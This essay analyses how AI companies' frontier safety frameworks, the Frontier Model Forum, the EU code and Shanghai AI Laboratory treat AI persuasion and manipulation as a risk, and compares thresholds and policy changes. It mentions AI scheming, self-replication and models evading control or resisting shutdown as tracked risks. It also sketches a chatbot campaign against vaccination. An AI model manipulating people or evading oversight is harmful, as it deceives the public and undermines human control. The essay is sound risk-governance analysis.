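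In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities had already published a joint paper on dangerous AI abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* listed cyberattack, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation among them. Some companies also shared advisers. METR, which the Frontier Model Forum credits with an early primer on frameworks, had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for signs of autonomous replication when it was still part of another organization.

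Law has since become another shared source. GovAI points out that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Those rules now shape what the companies write, as OpenAI's second framework shows, so a future match between a member's list and the Forum's might come from both following the same regulation.

With this much shared history, the members would probably have arrived at roughly the same three domains even if the Forum had published nothing. The Forum most likely helped with the wording and made members more confident that their competitors were doing the same. It may also have helped some companies decide to treat CBRN and cyber as the minimum.

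Nuclear risk is the only domain on the list where the timing suggests the Forum may have influenced a member's framework. On 30 January 2026 the Forum published its case for concentrating on security at nuclear sites, and twenty-five days later Anthropic adopted a policy with no nuclear threshold. Completely rewriting a policy takes longer than that, so the publication itself probably did not cause the change. But the Forum's workshops had been running since the previous summer, and Anthropic's staff could have heard the argument there. The argument was already circulating among members before the first virtual workshop, since OpenAI had moved nuclear risk out of its tracked categories in April 2025. Anthropic also had its own evidence from its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration. It is not clear from Anthropic's changelog which of these, if any, led to the change.

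## Risks that members tracked outside the Forum's domains

The Forum could report a consensus only on risks that several members already covered. It left out the use of AI to change what people believe or do, although two members have set thresholds for it. OpenAI tracked this risk as "persuasion" from December 2023 to April 2025, and Google has tracked it as "harmful manipulation" since September 2025.

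The Forum published its taxonomy report in June 2025, two months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and three months before Google added it. No member had a threshold for persuasion then, so a survey of members' frameworks couldn't have found any agreement on it. It is harder to explain why persuasion was missing from the Forum's first list, published in November 2024. OpenAI, a founding member, was then tracking persuasion as one of four categories, but the Forum gave autonomous systems as its example of a domain that might emerge later.

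### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded each tracked risk on a scale from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical". A model reached the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as just inside the medium level for persuasion. The company had promised not to release a model that still rated high after safeguards, so a high persuasion rating could in principle have delayed a product.

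OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025 because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The framework now covered only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society. It pointed to its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where images and videos come from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

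OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed, though its explanation is mainly about severity. The company had been scoring its models for persuasion, so measurement was probably not the main obstacle, but a high score may be a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed the five criteria. This makes Meta's published text the most likely source of the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable", which both companies use. It also makes it less likely that the two companies worked out the wording together in Forum meetings.

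An AI campaign that swung a national election might not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because it might kill nobody and do no economic damage that anyone could calculate. It would then fall outside the framework. OpenAI bars people from using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations, but it does both outside the framework.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, but did not make it a research category as it did with nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called persuasion's complete removal the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought persuasion was one of the best parts of the first framework, and noted that other companies' frameworks lacked it.

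Other outsiders disagreed about the decision. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its own rules on development and use. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake, while an anonymous AI safety researcher found it reasonable.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

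On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which it said built on its research into how generative AI can manipulate people. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, appears to be the latest version of the policy and still includes the level.

A model reaches Google's critical capability level for harmful manipulation if, by interacting with people, it can consistently bring about large changes in what they think and do in "identified high stakes contexts", and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google's framework does not list the high-stakes contexts.

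Google classes this as a misuse risk, so its threat model starts with a person or group that uses a released or stolen model to cause harm. For example, a foreign government might run thousands of chatbots that pose as local doctors during an epidemic and persuade people not to get vaccinated. This would fit the definition if enough people died.

A forged video of a real doctor giving the same advice would fit less well, because its viewers never interact with a model. OpenAI's 2023 category covered fixed content as well as conversations. The Frontier Model Forum has awarded grants for research on synthetic content, which includes forged videos, but neither its domains nor Google's threshold clearly covers them.

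Google runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to a critical level. For each level it sets an alert threshold, meant to warn Google before a model reaches that level. If a model passes the threshold, Google analyzes the risk and draws up a response, which may include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and verifying users. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google must also prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

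When deciding whether to release a model, Google may consider what is already available. If a rival's public model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Risk creep is therefore possible here too, even though Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline when judging whether a model has reached the level.

A Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed a new set of manipulation tests that includes human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Testing with people is a better method than asking one AI model to judge whether another's argument is convincing. The framework does not report any scores, so readers cannot tell from it how close Google's models are to the level.

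Google still marks its manipulation level as "exploratory" and says it may change it substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only just begun. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google introduced lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm from CBRN weapons and from models that might evade human control. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that could help someone cause that degree of harm by manipulating people would trigger nothing under the framework.

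In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI reviewed this version and liked the lower levels, but thought Google could better justify its choice of levels. That criticism applies especially to manipulation, because Google doesn't explain how many people a model would have to influence or how strongly.

### Manipulation in the other members' documents

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared companies' frameworks in November 2025. It listed harmful manipulation among Google's misuse domains and found no equivalent in OpenAI's tracked or research categories.

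OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, this time in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with regulations. The framework includes harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns that undermine democratic processes.

The standard for severe harm is also much lower there. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring a released model may work better than testing it beforehand. By the definition used here, OpenAI has named manipulation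 as a risk but does not track it.

Anthropic is a less clear case. On its page about voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, all four CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. If that system includes a tier for manipulation, as the description implies, Anthropic formally tracks the risk, although its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold for it.

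| Company and document | How it treats persuasion or manipulation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Tracked category | Yes, graded from low to critical |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Removed, left to product rules | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Listed as a systemic risk | Not yet defined |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 and 2026 | Misuse domain | Yes, exploratory |
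| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Not covered | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Covered | Apparently |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | No separate category | No |

Meta's cyber outcomes include fraud and scams. A scammer who uses a model to win a victim's trust is manipulating that victim, so Meta did track one harmful use of persuasion, though only for its economic damage.

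OpenAI and Anthropic very probably put manipulation on these lists because of European rules rather than their own judgment, since from 2025 on the risk has appeared only in documents they wrote for regulators. The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, which aims in part to protect democracy, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing it must assess. California's law has no such requirement, and Anthropic's December 2025 post about that law, which announced its compliance framework, did not include manipulation among the risks covered.

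Google's case is less clear. It added its manipulation level about ten weeks after the EU published the code, but it also had its own research on manipulation. It has not published a separate compliance document, so outsiders cannot compare what it would track voluntarily with what the rules require. Meta refused to sign the code, but Microsoft and Amazon also signed it, so they have the same duty to assess manipulation even if their 2025 frameworks left it out.

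### Emotional reliance and ordinary product rules

Companies also test for harms that have no threshold in any framework. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models. Emotional reliance means being so attached to a chatbot that one's relationships, health or work suffer. In such a test, a user might tell the model that they have stopped seeing friends because they prefer talking to it. A good answer would kindly encourage them to keep up with other people.

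A bad result on OpenAI's safety test for emotional reliance might well lead the company to change a model. But OpenAI studies emotional well-being outside its Preparedness Framework, so no level of reliance obliges the company to act, whereas a high rating in a tracked category would. OpenAI's promise to publish findings for major releases also applies to the tracked categories.

Emotional reliance would not fit Google's manipulation threshold either, since a lonely person can become attached to a chatbot without anyone misusing it. The reliance develops over weeks or months and affects people one at a time, so it poorly matches the Forum's idea of a sudden or irreversible catastrophe. Product rules are a sensible way to handle it. Similarly, Anthropic studies election integrity, child safety and the emotional effects of AI without setting thresholds for them in its voluntary policy.

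These programs show that a company can leave a danger out of a framework without ignoring it, but none of them shows that a member tracked a risk the Forum had missed.

### Harmful manipulation against the four features

The case that AI persuasion poses heightened marginal risk has grown stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that the AI systems it tested were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk 14 months earlier, before this evidence was available.

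If a hostile group wanted to persuade a million people to refuse a vaccine, and one conversation in 20 succeeded, it would need 20 million conversations. At ten minutes each, these would take human canvassers about 3.3 million hours and cost roughly $67 million at $20 an hour. A government could already pay that, so AI would add most for a small extremist group that could not, much as a model that explains laboratory work would add most for a novice.

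The damage could also be severe. If the disease killed 0.2% of the people who refused the vaccine and would otherwise have been safe, about 2,000 people would die. That is above the British threshold the Forum cites and might meet OpenAI's standard as well.

The risk to elections is more disputed. Deaths and financial losses don't measure the damage from a stolen election, and OpenAI's definition excludes that harm. But the US definition that the Frontier Model Forum also cites is broader and includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "national morale, and/or government functions". A manipulated election could meet that description without causing any deaths.

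The argument is weakest on credibility. In the vaccine example, the group still has to find 20 million people willing to talk to its chatbots, whereas participants in experiments have already agreed to take part. The change of mind also has to last until the person acts on it. Raising money for a good cause harms nobody, and a model that is good at honest argument may be no better at deception. The experts at the Forum's nuclear workshops did think that AI could help an attacker deceive staff, but the attacker would need to deceive only a few people in the right jobs, which is easier to imagine than a model changing the minds of a whole population.

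Google DeepMind tracks manipulation as a risk, but says the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself, so very costly security to protect a manipulative model from theft is not justified. During a vaccine campaign, for example, health officials would probably notice that refusals were rising and could respond. The harm from a manipulated election would not be sudden either, but it could be irreversible, because the winner may hold office for years even if the manipulation comes to light a week later. The Forum's wording requires only that harm be sudden or irreversible, not both.

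Google included manipulation even though its harm is slower. It recommends the same security level for manipulation as for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It gives a similar reason for not recommending a higher level for cyberattacks, which is that society can adapt.

Manipulation arguably has the first two features, but it is unclear whether it has the others. The Forum considers unlikely paths to harm, and it listed autonomous behavior while admitting that such risks had no precedent. By the same standard, it could list manipulation as an emerging domain. It has not published an assessment of manipulation, so its reasons for leaving the risk out are unknown.

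### A longer list from Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute outside the Forum, made a different choice. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming by AI systems
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
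- collusion between AI systems

Four of these would fall roughly under the Forum's single heading of autonomous behavior. Persuasion is the clearest addition to the Forum's domains. The laboratory looks for threats to public health, national security and "societal stability", and including societal stability makes it much easier to count influence over public opinion as a risk.

The laboratory sets two limits for each risk. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A model that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or released further until its developer has reduced the risk. The team tested 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattacks. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores on persuasion and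 manipulation.

A company that followed this framework in July 2025 would therefore have needed more precautions against persuasion than against hacking. That ranking looks odd now, after a year in which AI agents broke into real companies, but the tests covered only models available by 10 July 2025. The yellow zone also has a low threshold for persuasion. The laboratory counts any significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation, although people also change their minds for good reasons. It also counts shifts in other AI models' opinions, which are weaker evidence about people.

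All the models in the test came from other developers, so the laboratory could put them in the yellow zone without delaying its own products. If Forum members set a strict persuasion threshold, it could delay theirs.

The Shanghai list weakens the Forum's argument that countries are more likely to agree on a short list. The European Union and a Chinese laboratory both put manipulation on their lists in July 2025. They agree that it is a serious risk, though they may disagree about which political messages are manipulative and which are ordinary campaigning.

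### Whether an industry body favors a short list

When the Forum launched in July 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that the companies were trying to avoid regulation. She said that fears about machines taking over distracted people from existing problems such as data theft and surveillance. Her criticism goes beyond manipulation, and adding one more domain to the Forum's list would probably not satisfy her.

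Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake for a company to defend only against dangers it can describe in detail. His objection concerns OpenAI, but it also applies to the Forum's method, which asks for a credible path to extreme harm. This requirement favors risks that experts have studied for decades, such as biological weapons. Manipulation may look less credible partly because fewer people have tried to write out the steps by which it could cause extreme harm.

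The companies also have an incentive to keep the list of domains short. Every new domain means more tests, more safeguards and perhaps a delayed release, and the Forum's members pay for its work and sit on its board. Persuasive models are useful in businesses such as advertising and sales, so a limit on persuasion could affect ordinary business more than a limit on help with pathogens would. This is a reason for suspicion, but there is no public evidence that members kept manipulation off the list to protect their products. OpenAI and Google both adopted a threshold for it without the Forum requiring one, and Google's is still in place.

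The Forum responds to the general criticism by saying that companies' broader policies cover the other risks. It adds that sorting risks by severity lets a company put most of its effort where the possible harm is greatest.

OpenAI's handling of persuasion is a fair test of that answer. The company kept other policies, which may suit influence operations better than tests before release, because a single persuasive message looks much like ordinary advertising, while a coordinated campaign shows up as a pattern across many accounts. But monitoring for such patterns starts only after the model is in use, and it doesn't work on models that people download and run themselves. OpenAI also gave up its commitment to hold back a model that became too persuasive, and its other policies don't replace that commitment.
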